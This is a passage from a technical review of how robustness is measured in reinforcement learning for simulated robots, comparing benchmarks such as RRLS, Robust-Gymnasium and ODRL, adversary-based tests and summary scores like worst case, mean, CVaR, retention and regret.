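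Apart from sampling noise, the measured return is thus an upper bound on the true worst-case return. A weak or undertrained adversary makes the policy look better than it is, so a reader can't tell from a high score alone whether the policy is robust or the adversary is weak.

This makes it risky to test a policy against its own training adversary. The agent has practised against that adversary, and a method scores high if its adversary learned badly. NR-MDP's return of 10,990 on HalfCheetah is far above the best average of any RRLS method on the grid, which was 6,170 for domain randomization. The policy may resist corrupted torques well, or the adversary may have had little influence.

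On the pendulum task, Curi and colleagues froze each trained policy and then trained a new adversary against it. Only RH-UCRL passed this test. RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations, 2020), which trains the agent against several adversaries so that it can't specialise in beating one, failed. So did BestResponse, a version of RH-UCRL whose adversary doesn't explore. Both had learned to keep the pole up while their training adversaries were disturbing it.

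BestResponse also failed in the parameter test on the pendulum because its adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another. The agent learned to handle that mass and performed poorly at others. A test against the training adversary would have used the small mass again and would not have revealed the problem.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that the approximate adversaries commonly used in robust training leave "blind spots", which can make a policy unstable or too cautious. Their method trains a network to steer whole episodes towards bad outcomes within a set distance of the original dynamics. It also samples a model more often if the current policy does badly on it.

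### Better attackers and what they cost

The most common remedy is to freeze the finished policy and train a fresh adversary against it, as in the pendulum test. Curi and colleagues trained theirs with SAC for 200 episodes. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine and colleagues trained each adversary with TD3 for 5 million steps, or at least 5,000 episodes. Five million steps is also the agent's own training budget and the maximum length of RRLS's three-parameter grid test. With 12 methods, five tasks and ten training seeds, the study needed 600 adversaries and 3 billion steps. According to the paper, an ordinary TD3 run takes 14 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, training the adversaries alone would take about 350 days on one card.

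Zouitine and colleagues also checked whether these adversaries had trained for long enough. They plotted the agent's return during the adversary's training, and it dropped quickly and then leveled off, with more variation on HumanoidStandup. More steps of the same training therefore probably wouldn't have lowered the scores much. A different learning rate or a better random start might still have produced a stronger adversary, because the curve also flattens when an adversary is stuck on a mediocre attack.

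Recent papers on robust training test the frozen policy against a newly trained adversary. *UACER* (2025) also uses a parameter sweep. Every five rounds of training, the researchers run the policy without an adversary over a range of masses and frictions and record the average return. At the end, they freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* describes a similar final test, with means and standard deviations over five seeds on four tasks. Training a new adversary is much fairer than reusing the one from training, but the result still depends on how well one attacker's settings suit the policy.

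How robust an agent looks depends on the attackers used to test it. The best measurement of that dependence concerns attackers that falsify the agent's observations, with a limit on how far they may distort each number. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers per agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that control how an attacker learns. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent often produced weak ones against another. An agent can therefore look robust merely because the tester tuned the attackers on a different agent.

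Adversaries that change the physics learn in much the same way, so they probably have the same weakness, though an experiment on observations can't show how large the effect would be. Repeating this experiment with changed dynamics would take a lot of computation, since 2,328 attackers at 5 million steps each would need 11.6 billion steps to test a single policy.

A tester who runs several attackers can report the lowest return among them. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports results for a handful of observation attacks and lists the worst score in a separate column. Adding an attacker can lower that minimum but never raise it, so the bound on worst-case return can only get tighter. With thousands of attackers, random variation lowers the minimum as it does on a large grid, but rerunning the most damaging attacker on new episodes would correct for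 this with little extra computation.

Transferring attackers between methods takes the least computation. If the RRLS researchers had run RARL's policies against NR-MDP's adversaries and vice versa, each method would have faced the same two kinds of disturbance, with no further training. But an attacker learns the weaknesses of the policy it trains against, and another policy may not share them. Curi and colleagues note that even the worst adversary for the best possible policy may not be the worst one for the policy under test. Andam and colleagues' attackers often did badly with borrowed settings even when they trained against the new agent, and an attacker transferred without retraining would probably do worse. Transferred attackers are useful for exposing weaknesses, but withstanding them is a rather easy test.

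### Limiting how fast the physics can change

An unrestricted adversary can multiply a torso's mass between two time steps, while real machines wear or pick up load gradually. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* therefore puts a speed limit on the adversary. Zouitine and colleagues rescale three masses or frictions to run from 0 to 1, collect them in a vector $\psi$, and require

$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L.$$

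With $L=0$ the physics stays fixed, and with a large enough $L$ the adversary is unrestricted again. The main tests use $L=0.001$, so a parameter needs all 1,000 steps of an episode to cross its full range. HalfCheetah's friction, for example, has a range 3.9 wide and can change by at most 0.0039 per step. In the two-step example, the best an adversary can do is 12 if it can't get from H to L in one step.

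Under this rule, the adversary's next options depend on the current parameters as well as on the robot's position. The paper tests agents with three levels of information:

- **Oracle-TC** observes the state and the true parameters $\psi$. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the corresponding value updates converge, without assuming rectangularity.
- **Stacked-TC** observes the state together with the previous state and action, from which it can partly infer $\psi$.
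- **Vanilla TC** observes only the state. There may be no optimal policy that depends on the state alone.

For the agents that don't see $\psi$, the paper proves a weaker result. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case value changes by at most

$$L' = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r$$

per time step, where $L_P$ limits the change in next-state probabilities and $L_r$ the change in reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first coefficient is 9,900, while the total return can't exceed 100, so the bound is only informative when the probabilities barely change. In a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, even a tiny change in mass can move all the probability to a slightly different next state. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about these experiments.

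Zouitine and colleagues also argue that, under rectangularity, the speed limit doesn't exclude the best solutions to the unrestricted problem, because the best adversary follows a fixed rule. But a fixed rule can still prescribe a heavy torso in one state and a light one in the next, and the adversary would then exceed the limit when the robot moved between them.

The experiments compared versions of RARL and M2TD3 that included the limit with the ordinary versions, domain randomization and TD3. All 12 methods used TD3 as the base learner and trained for 5 million steps. The scores below are averaged over five tasks and scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

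| Method | Speed-limited adversary | Static worst case | Static average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-TC M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Vanilla TC M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Oracle-TC RARL | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| Stacked-TC M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Stacked-TC RARL | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Vanilla TC RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Oracle M2TD3 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
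| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Oracle RARL | −0.86 | −0.25 | −1.04 |

Limiting the adversary's speed during training clearly helped. Oracle M2TD3 and Oracle-TC M2TD3 both see the true parameters, but Oracle-TC M2TD3, which trained with the limit, scored 3.07 against the speed-limited adversary, while Oracle M2TD3 scored 1.39. This supports the claim that an unrestricted training adversary makes policies too cautious for slowly changing physics. The advantage over domain randomization is less consistent, since vanilla TC RARL only matched it. Extra information didn't always help either. Stacked-TC M2TD3 did worse than plain TD3 on HumanoidStandup.

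The gains mostly disappear in the static worst case. Vanilla TC M2TD3 scored an average of 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.68, against 1.00 for ordinary M2TD3. Results also differed widely between tasks. On Ant, the worst-case return was −271 for vanilla TC M2TD3 and 2,323 for M2TD3, but on HalfCheetah vanilla TC M2TD3 did better, with 3,287 against 2,032.

The first and last columns rank all 12 methods in the same order, and most of the scores are close. The raw returns follow the same pattern. On Ant, domain randomization scored 7,247 against the adversary and 7,501 on average over the static grid, but 20 on the worst grid model. An adversary that could start an episode at that model and stay there would have reduced the return to about 20. The adversary probably couldn't do this because episodes start from random parameters, as they do in the paper's scripted tests, and it changes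 them too slowly to reach the hardest region in time. If so, this "worst-case" test mostly measures average performance, with a small penalty for drift.

The scripted tests replace the learned adversary with a rule. Parameters start at random values, then change by random steps of up to 0.1, follow a cosine wave, or move towards a corner of the set along a linear, exponential or logarithmic path. Policies are easy to compare because they all face the same rule, but the rule isn't adapted to each policy's weaknesses. On Hopper, plain TD3 outscored both domain randomization and M2TD3 under all five rules. On the linear path, for example, TD3 scored 1,722, domain randomization 1,419 and M2TD3 970. Against the learned adversary, TD3 fell to 777, while domain randomization scored 1,642 and M2TD3 1,120. Chen and colleagues include both scheduled and adversarial changes in RobustRLlib.

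## Where and when a disturbance enters

Altered masses, pushes on the foot and corrupted torques all change how a robot moves. A robot can also fail because of a false sensor reading, and an agent can learn badly because of a noisy reward signal. Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al., ICLR 2025) covers all of these disturbances in one suite. Users choose where a disturbance enters, how often it acts within an episode, and whether it is present in training, testing or both.

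### One disturbed step

Gu and colleagues add modules called disruptors to the usual loop of state, action and reward. Suppose a hopper has a noisy sensor, a weak motor and an unusually heavy torso. One time step then runs as follows:

1. The simulator produces the true state $s_t$ and the true reward $r_t$.
2. The observation disruptor turns them into $\tilde s_t = D_s(s_t)$ and $\tilde r_t = D_r(r_t)$. The agent receives only these altered values.
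3. The policy picks an action $a_t$ for the state $\tilde s_t$.
4. The action disruptor replaces it with $\tilde a_t = D_a(a_t)$, here a smaller torque than the policy ordered.
5. The environment disruptor sets the dynamics $P_t$, here those of a hopper with a heavy torso, and the simulator draws the next state from $P_t(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a_t)$.

The simulator always continues from the true state, so a false reading does harm only through the action that follows from it. An action disturbance is closer to changed dynamics. If the executed action depends only on the state and the chosen action, a tester can fold the disturbance into the transition model:

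$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \mid s,a}\big[P(s' \mid s,\tilde a)\big].$$

A policy can't distinguish a weak motor from a robot with different physics. A test that disturbs the policy's actions therefore tests changed dynamics, though with the same limits as NR-MDP's adversary.

Reward noise matters only while the agent is learning, because a frozen policy doesn't use the reward. The formal objective in Robust-Gymnasium also sums the rewards that the environment produces, not the noisy versions that the agent receives. Chen and colleagues apply reward noise only in training and test the policy under nominal conditions.

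### Many tasks, fewer with changed physics

Robust-Gymnasium has more than 60 tasks in eleven families.

| Family | Tasks | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Box2D | 3 | simple games, such as car racing |
| MuJoCo | 11 | walking robots and similar control tasks |
| Maze | 2 | a ball or a four-legged robot looks for a goal |
| Fetch | 4 | an arm pushes, slides or lifts objects |
| Franka Kitchen | not given | an arm completes several kitchen chores |
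| Dexterous Hand | 5 | a hand turns a pen, an egg or a block |
| Adroit | 4 | a hand on a free arm, for example opening a door |
| HumanoidBench | 4 | a humanoid with two dexterous hands |
| Robosuite | 12 | one or two arms handle objects |
| Safety MuJoCo | 9 | control tasks with limits, for example on speed |
| MAMuJoCo | 12 | several agents control one robot together |

The Robust-Gymnasium paper's overview marks changes to the environment for only two task families, MuJoCo and robosuite, and its lists of example tasks include altered dynamics only for MuJoCo. Those ten MuJoCo tasks are the six from RRLS plus Swimmer, Humanoid, Pusher and Reacher. For changed masses and frictions, Robust-Gymnasium therefore extends RRLS only modestly, and most of its extra breadth is in observations, actions and rewards.

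According to the Robust Gymnasium documentation, the project now has at least 170 tasks. Part of the increase may come from counting versions of tasks separately, since the paper lists four versions of each MuJoCo task.

Gu and colleagues describe four modes of disturbance:

- **Random disturbance** adds noise from a bell curve or a uniform range. It can affect observations, rewards, actions or the environment.
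- **Adversarial disturbance** can enter at the same places, but an opponent picks the values.
- **Internal dynamics shift** changes the robot itself, for instance by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
- **External disturbance** changes the workspace, for instance through wind, a table at a different distance or a second arm that gets in the way.

The modes overlap because "random" and "adversarial" describe how a value is chosen, while "internal" and "external" describe what changes. A randomly drawn torso length is both random and internal. The paper also lists gravity and wind as external factors but classes an experiment that varies them as an internal shift. To reproduce a test, a reader therefore needs more than the mode's name, including the quantity changed, its range and the rule for changing it. RobustRLlib later recorded these separately.

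Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. On the Ant task, the false states it supplied to PPO lowered returns more than uniform noise did.

### How often and for how long

Disruptors can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random times. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues disturbed the actions of PPO on Ant every 50 steps, and performance fell steadily as they raised the strength from 0.01 to 0.1. In another, they disturbed the observations at a strength of 0.15, and performance fell more when they did so every 50 steps than every 100.

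A full episode of 1,000 steps has about 20 disturbances at the shorter interval and 10 at the longer one, so the comparison changes the total amount of disturbance as well as its timing. To isolate the effect of timing, a tester could keep the number of disturbances fixed and vary only their spacing.

When a disturbance changes the dynamics, its duration also matters. A false sensor reading can be gone at the next step, but a heavier torso stays heavy until something resets it. A change applied "every 50 steps" could be brief or last for the full 50 steps, so the protocol has to specify how long each change lasts.

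### Disturbed training and disturbed testing

Gu and colleagues use two main settings. The disruptor acts during both training and testing in the "in-training" setting, but only during testing in the "post-training" setting. A disruptor can be present or absent in each phase, which gives four possible combinations that measure different things.

| Training | Testing | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
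| nominal | nominal | ordinary performance |
| nominal | disturbed | response to a change that was absent from training |
| disturbed | disturbed in the same way | learning and acting under a familiar disturbance |
| disturbed | nominal | the cost or benefit of disturbed training in normal conditions |

The researchers tested PPO on HalfCheetah in both settings, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, particularly when PPO had trained without it. A good score after training with a disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a policy would cope with the same disturbance if it had not trained with it.

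Gu and colleagues don't use their labels consistently. In an experiment called a "post-training attack on reward", PPO was trained with noisy rewards and tested without noise, which is the reverse of their definition of a post-training attack. They suggest that such training may even improve performance under ideal conditions.

The in-training setting also makes robust and ordinary methods harder to distinguish. If the environment draws a new gravity for every episode, plain PPO is in effect training with domain randomization. This makes PPO more robust, so a method designed for robustness may have only a small lead over it. The setting is still useful to an engineer who can reproduce the expected disturbances in the simulator, and Gu and colleagues note that it is common in robotics for that reason.

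*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested already trained policies under 192 combinations of attacks and defences, but the attacks altered observations and left the dynamics unchanged.

### OMPO on Ant and Hopper

Robust-Gymnasium's main experiments on changed dynamics use OMPO, a method for learning while the physics changes. OMPO keeps a small store of fresh experience and a large store of older experience, which may come from an earlier policy or different physics. It trains a classifier to distinguish the two and uses the classifier's output to correct what it learns from the older data. Gu and colleagues tested OMPO in the in-training setting on Ant with varying gravity and wind, and on Hopper with varying body lengths.

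For Ant, the published schedule is

$$g(i) = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i), \qquad w(i) = 1.0 + 0.2\,\sin(0.5\,i),$$

where the code uses the episode number for $i$. Gravity swings between 9.81, the normal value, and 19.62, twice the normal value. The wind varies between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second, while the standard task has no wind.

The paper describes these changes as noise at each step, but the formula keeps gravity constant throughout an episode, which this report calls a static perturbation. The schedule comes from *OMPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method. *OMPO* varies the Ant's conditions within an episode by adding a random number between −3 and 3 to gravity, and a smaller one to the wind, at every time step.

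The schedule for Hopper is unclear. The text refers to a formula that the appendix labels as Walker's. The appendix also contains the schedule that *OMPO* uses for Hopper, but labels that as Walker's too. The two schedules would produce very different robots. Hopper's default torso length is 0.2 and its default foot length is 0.195.

| Schedule | Torso length | Multiple of default | Foot length | Multiple of default |
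|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula cited in the text | 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.26–0.77 |
| Hopper schedule in *OMPO* | 0.3–0.5 | 1.5–2.5 | 0.29–0.49 | 1.5–2.5 |

The hopper's foot is always shorter than normal with the first schedule and always longer with the second. Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to check the code to find out which change was used to test OMPO.

Gu and colleagues report that OMPO's performance declined significantly on both tasks compared with stationary, undisturbed conditions, but they don't quantify the decline in the text. They used three training seeds for single-agent experiments.

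The decline on Ant has at least two possible causes. The physics changes from episode to episode, but gravity is also 1.5 times its normal value on average and there is always a headwind. A strong policy might score lower in those conditions even if they never changed. Robust-Gymnasium can also hold gravity at 14.715 and wind at 1.0, the averages of the changing schedule. Comparing the fixed and changing versions would show how much the variation itself reduces performance.

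The agent also met the changes repeatedly during training, so they were not unforeseen. OMPO's settings list 300,000 training steps, which is at least 300 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The Ant schedule repeats about every 12.6 episodes, so the agent went through the whole range of gravity at least 23 times. Its score therefore measures how well OMPO learned with recurring changes. To test OMPO on unforeseen dynamics, one could train it at normal gravity without wind, freeze the policy and then start the schedule.

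Gu and colleagues ran only OMPO on these two tasks, so the experiment also can't show how OMPO ranks against other methods. *OMPO* reports that, under changing physics, the method outperformed CaDM, which learns a general model of the dynamics, and CEMRL, which tries to infer what has changed. It also performed satisfactorily on Ant and Humanoid under larger swings in gravity, while CEMRL deteriorated. These results are compatible with the decline in Robust-Gymnasium, because a method can lose a lot of return and still lose less than other methods.

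Gu and colleagues compared three robust methods on two robosuite tasks, again with the disturbance present in training. In one task, the distance to a door varied with the height of its handle, and in the other, an object's position varied with its colour. RSC, which rewrites its training data to break misleading correlations, was more stable than ATLA and DBC. ATLA trains against false observations, and DBC learns a simplified description of the state. The tasks suit RSC's design particularly well, and neither varies masses or frictions, so RSC's lead is weak evidence of how it would handle a heavier robot.

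### What counts as the original environment

Gu and colleagues write that they usually measure robustness by "the performance in the original (deployment) environment". In robotics the two environments usually differ, since the original is the undisturbed simulator and the deployment environment is where the robot will eventually work.

The paper supports both readings. It describes the nominal environment as the one the agent was "originally expected to interact with", and the reward experiment ends with a test without disturbances. But its formal objective is return under perturbed dynamics, and the in-training setting keeps the disruptor on during testing.

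The meaning of "original" could reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A returns 3,000 under nominal dynamics and 500 under changed dynamics, while policy B returns 2,400 and 2,100. Policy A ranks higher if "original" means nominal, and policy B ranks higher if it means the changed deployment conditions.

The score measures the response to changed physics only under the deployment reading, and even then a reader needs the nominal return to see how much the return fell. Neither reading gives the lowest return over a set of models. Gu and colleagues mention worst-case and average scores over shifted environments as alternatives, but don't adopt them as their usual measure.

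Some papers on individual methods use a clearer protocol. Kim and Sreenath varied the mass, inertia, friction and motor torque of the two-legged Walker one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal in steps of 0.1. They report results from 0.8 to 1.2, which they count as within the training range, separately from results outside it. This split shows whether a method still works beyond familiar conditions, but they also describe the policies as trained under nominal dynamics, which makes it less clear what values between 0.8 and 1.2 the policies were trained on. The sweep leaves out combinations, such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor.

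### Practice on the changed robot

A benchmark can also let the agent train for a short time under the new dynamics. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pairs a standard source environment with a target environment that differs only in its dynamics. In the main experiments, each method trained for 1 million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target, and its score was its return in the target.

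One hundred thousand steps give the agent at least 100 episodes of 1,000 steps on the same robot used for the test. A policy that at first fell over immediately could still score well if it learned quickly. ODRL therefore measures transfer (how well an agent reuses what it learned in one environment when training in another) rather than robustness.

For Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, ODRL multiplies gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. It also restricts the movement of joints, as if they were broken, and changes the size of body parts. Each robot has 20 changes, for a total of 80 locomotion tasks. Another 18 tasks send an ant through altered mazes, and 24 use a robot hand with stiff or shortened fingers.

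Lyu and colleagues tested a selection of these tasks with five training seeds, and no method was best on all of them. PAR, which penalises source data that fits the target poorly, did best on locomotion but failed on the mazes and the robot hand. Plain SAC, trained on data from both environments with no special treatment, did well under many of the changes. A larger change wasn't always harder to learn. When the only target data was a small fixed dataset, almost all methods did quite well on an ant with severely restricted ankles.

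One ODRL result is relevant to the ambiguous score in Robust-Gymnasium. On an ant with half the usual friction, VGDF performed well in the target but poorly in the source. Two other methods, DARC and SAC_IW, learned fairly good policies for the source but performed poorly in the target. Lyu and colleagues conclude that source performance is not a reliable guide to target performance. If that also holds for frozen policies, a score from the nominal environment is a poor substitute for a test under changed dynamics. However, the evidence covers only two tasks, and every method had some data from the target.

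ODRL's environments would also work for a robustness test if the tester froze each policy before its first step in the target. The SAC_tune baseline already comes close to this, because it trains entirely in the source and then continues in the target. Its return just before the switch would be a robustness score, and its later gain would measure adaptation, but the published comparison uses only final performance. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps to ODRL's original purpose, reusing its gravity, friction and body-shape changes to test another transfer method.

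### Changes in the middle of a run

Other recent suites focus on change over time. *NS-Gym* (2025) is a toolkit for non-stationary Markov decision processes, whose rules change as the agent acts. It extends the same Gymnasium interface as RRLS and compares six approaches. It also varies whether the agent knows exactly what has changed or only that something has. Two tests with the same change in friction can therefore differ in difficulty, because an agent that knows about the change can start to adjust before it slips.

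*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, covers agents that adapt from recent experience rather than by further training. It recommends that benchmarks vary the source of the change, its pattern over time, what the agent can observe, and how much recent experience the agent can use. The patterns include abrupt, gradual, recurring and adversarial changes. Robust-Gymnasium's Ant schedule is a recurring change, while the speed-limited adversary from *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* makes gradual ones. The survey also recommends measuring recovery time, the number of steps until the return is close to that of an agent with full knowledge. Recovery time can't be read from an episode's total return, because a robot that stumbles badly and recovers can earn the same total as one that limps to the end.

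*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, introduces abrupt changes partway through a task. It notes that related robustness benchmarks normally set the external conditions before the policy's first action. The changes affect irrelevant features of the scene, the scene's geometry and the path the robot must take, rather than masses or frictions. Each test has two runs with identical actions up to the moment of the change, which happens in only one of them. This makes the effect of the change easier to measure by removing differences that arose earlier in the episode. The same design would work for a hopper whose torso suddenly becomes heavier mid-stride.

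## Worst-case, average and other summary scores

A grid test gives one estimated return per model, so a policy tested on an RRLS three-parameter set has 1,000 estimated returns. To rank methods, researchers reduce these returns to one or two summary scores, and the choice of score can affect which method ranks first.

### Three policies and five scores

Take three invented policies and five models, starting with the nominal one.

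| Policy | Model 1 (nominal) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Let $J_k$ be a policy's return on model $k$, with $K$ models in all and the nominal model as $k=1$. The grid minimum and the weighted mean are

$$\min_k J_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k J_k,$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Equal weights give RRLS's average.

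Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between the two. The tester sorts the returns from the lowest, $J_{(1)}$, to the highest, $J_{(K)}$, and averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_{(i)}, \qquad m = \alpha K.$$

Retention divides the returns on the changed models by the policy's own nominal return:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=2}^{K} \frac{J_k}{J_1}.$$

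Regret compares the policy with the best possible policy for each model:

$$\text{regret}_k = J_k^* - J_k, \qquad J_k^* = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; p_k).$$

A tester can report the largest regret or the mean regret. In the example, the best of the three policies on each model stands in for $J_k^*$.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Mean, equal weights | 71 | 65 | 40 |
| CVaR, worst two models | 35 | 61 | 40 |
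| Retention | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 50 | 30 | 60 |

A wins on the mean and C wins on retention alone. B wins on the other three scores.

### What each score takes for granted

The minimum suits a machine for which a single failure is unacceptable, but it depends heavily on where the tester cuts off the range. Without model 5, A's minimum rises from 10 to 60 and B's from 60 to 62. Without model 4 as well, A's minimum is 90 and B's is 65. Two testers who disagree slightly about the plausible range could therefore publish opposite rankings of the same policies.

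A mean suits a manufacturer that runs thousands of robots and can accept losing a few. Weighting the models equally assumes that they occur equally often. If model 5 has weight $w$ and the other four share the rest equally, A's mean score exceeds B's by $20 - 70w$, so B has the higher mean when model 5 makes up more than two sevenths (about 29 per cent) of cases.

The comparison also depends on whether the mean includes the nominal model. A and B both average 63.75 on the four changed models, so A's lead comes entirely from the nominal one.

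The mean can also hide failures, particularly on a large grid. A policy that returns 7,500 on 990 models and zero on the other ten has a mean of 7,425, only 1 per cent below that of a policy that returns 7,500 on all 1,000.

CVaR depends less on any single model than the minimum does, but the tester has to choose $\alpha$. In the example, B leads when $\alpha$ is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, the two policies tie at 0.8, and A leads at 1. The choice is easier to interpret if CVaR is defined equivalently as the lowest weighted mean an opponent could produce when no model's weight may exceed $1/(\alpha K)$. With $\alpha = 1$, all weights must be equal, which gives the mean. With $\alpha = 1/K$, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst model, which gives the minimum. CVaR therefore suits a tester who doesn't know how common the models are but is confident that no small group of them makes up most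 of the cases.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the equivalent definition to train policies. Their method, AD-RRL, trains a diffusion model, which is a network that generates whole episodes by gradually removing noise. It steers the model towards episodes with low returns and trains the policy on those episodes. They report that AD-RRL outperformed existing robust methods when physical parameters changed.

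Their CVaR is calculated over episodes, while the formula above is calculated over models, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that on every model a hopper finishes 90% of its episodes with a return of 1,100 and falls in the other 10% with a return of 100. Its expected return is 1,000 on every model, so its CVaR over models is 1,000 for any $\alpha$, but the worst tenth of its episodes average 100. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported CVaR was calculated over episodes or models.

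Retention works best for comparing several disturbances on one policy. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, to insert a battery into a mouse. At the largest change they measured, the policy kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. These ratios can be compared fairly because both are relative to the same nominal performance. Nominal performance differs between policies, and a policy can raise its retention by doing worse on the nominal model. For example, policy C has perfect retention because it performs equally poorly everywhere.

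Retention also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every episode earned an extra 100 points, A's return on model 5 would rise from 10 to 55 per cent of its nominal return, although the robot would behave as before. Rankings by minimum, mean and regret would not change. Negative returns make the ratio meaningless, and HalfCheetah can produce them because RRLS penalises it for moving backwards. For Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, whose grids leave out the nominal model, a tester would also need an extra run to measure the nominal return.

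Regret deals better with models that are too hard for any policy. Suppose a sixth model is so slippery that the best possible return is 5, and all three policies achieve it. Each policy's minimum then falls to 5, but its regret on that model is zero, so the largest regrets stay at 50, 30 and 60.

The drawback is that nobody knows $J_k^*$ for a simulated robot. Training a specialist for each of 1,000 models, at 5 million steps each, would take 5 billion steps per task. Replacing $J_k^*$ with the best return among the tested policies on each model requires no extra training, but it tends to underestimate regret, and adding a policy can change the ranking of the others. If a fourth policy returned 130 on the nominal model, B's largest regret would rise from 30 to 60 while A's stayed at 50, so A would rank above B even though neither policy had changed.

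### The reversal in the RRLS results

The table gives the grid minimum and then the mean, over ten training seeds, for the five methods that Zouitine and colleagues tested on RRLS's three-parameter sets. The last row averages the five tasks after rescaling each score so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Task | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 960 / 4,651 | −745 / 4,198 |
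| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1,389 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 48,318 / 92,972 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 360 / 2,493 | 16 / 1,501 |
| Rescaled average | 0 / 0 | 0.52 / 1.68 | 1 / 1 | 0.33 / −0.30 | −0.58 / −0.58 |

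M2TD3 has the best worst-case score on four of the five tasks. Domain randomization has the best mean score on all five, though its lead on HumanoidStandup is tiny compared with the spread across seeds.

This reversal largely follows from what the methods optimise. Domain randomization's training objective is nearly the same as the grid mean, while M2TD3's is closer to the minimum. On Ant, M2TD3's mean is 1,924 lower than domain randomization's, but its worst case is 2,303 higher. Domain randomization fails almost completely on its worst Ant model, but this has almost no effect on its mean because that model is one of 1,000.

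RARL is robust in a less useful way. It has a better worst case than TD3 on all five tasks but a lower mean on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On HalfCheetah, it raises the worst case from −546 to −212 while the mean falls from 2,351 to 207. A robot that hardly moves under any conditions avoids very low scores even in the worst ones. RARL resembles policy C on Hopper, where its minimum is 62 per cent of its mean, compared with 23 per cent for M2TD3 and 15 per cent for domain randomization, but its mean is the lowest of the five methods. Zouitine and colleagues warn, based on such results, that robust methods can produce policies of little practical use.

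The text of the RRLS paper lists HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker as the tasks on which domain randomization fails to beat RARL in the worst case. But in the paper's table, domain randomization leads on those three tasks, and RARL leads on Ant and HumanoidStandup.

HalfCheetah is the exception to the reversal, where domain randomization beats M2TD3 on both scores. Its worst-case lead, 2,211 to 2,032, is not statistically significant. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is inherently well balanced even when its mass or friction changes, so training for the worst case helps little.

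This explanation is doubtful. Plain TD3 averages 2,351 on the HalfCheetah grid but drops to −546 on the worst model, so some of the changes are severe. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, vanilla TC M2TD3, which trained against a speed-limited adversary, beat both M2TD3 and domain randomization in the worst case on the same grid and had a mean of 8,468. Training against an adversary can therefore improve scores on HalfCheetah a lot, so M2TD3's scores there may reflect problems with its training.

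### The same sets in two other papers

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* has the same lead author and date as the RRLS paper, and its figures for TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3 and RARL are identical to the RRLS figures. It adds new methods to the comparison but doesn't test whether the old results replicate.

With the new methods, improving the worst case no longer seems to require giving up average return. Vanilla TC M2TD3 beat domain randomization on both scores on every task except Ant, where it was behind on both. A trade-off among five methods may only mean that none of them does very well on both scores.

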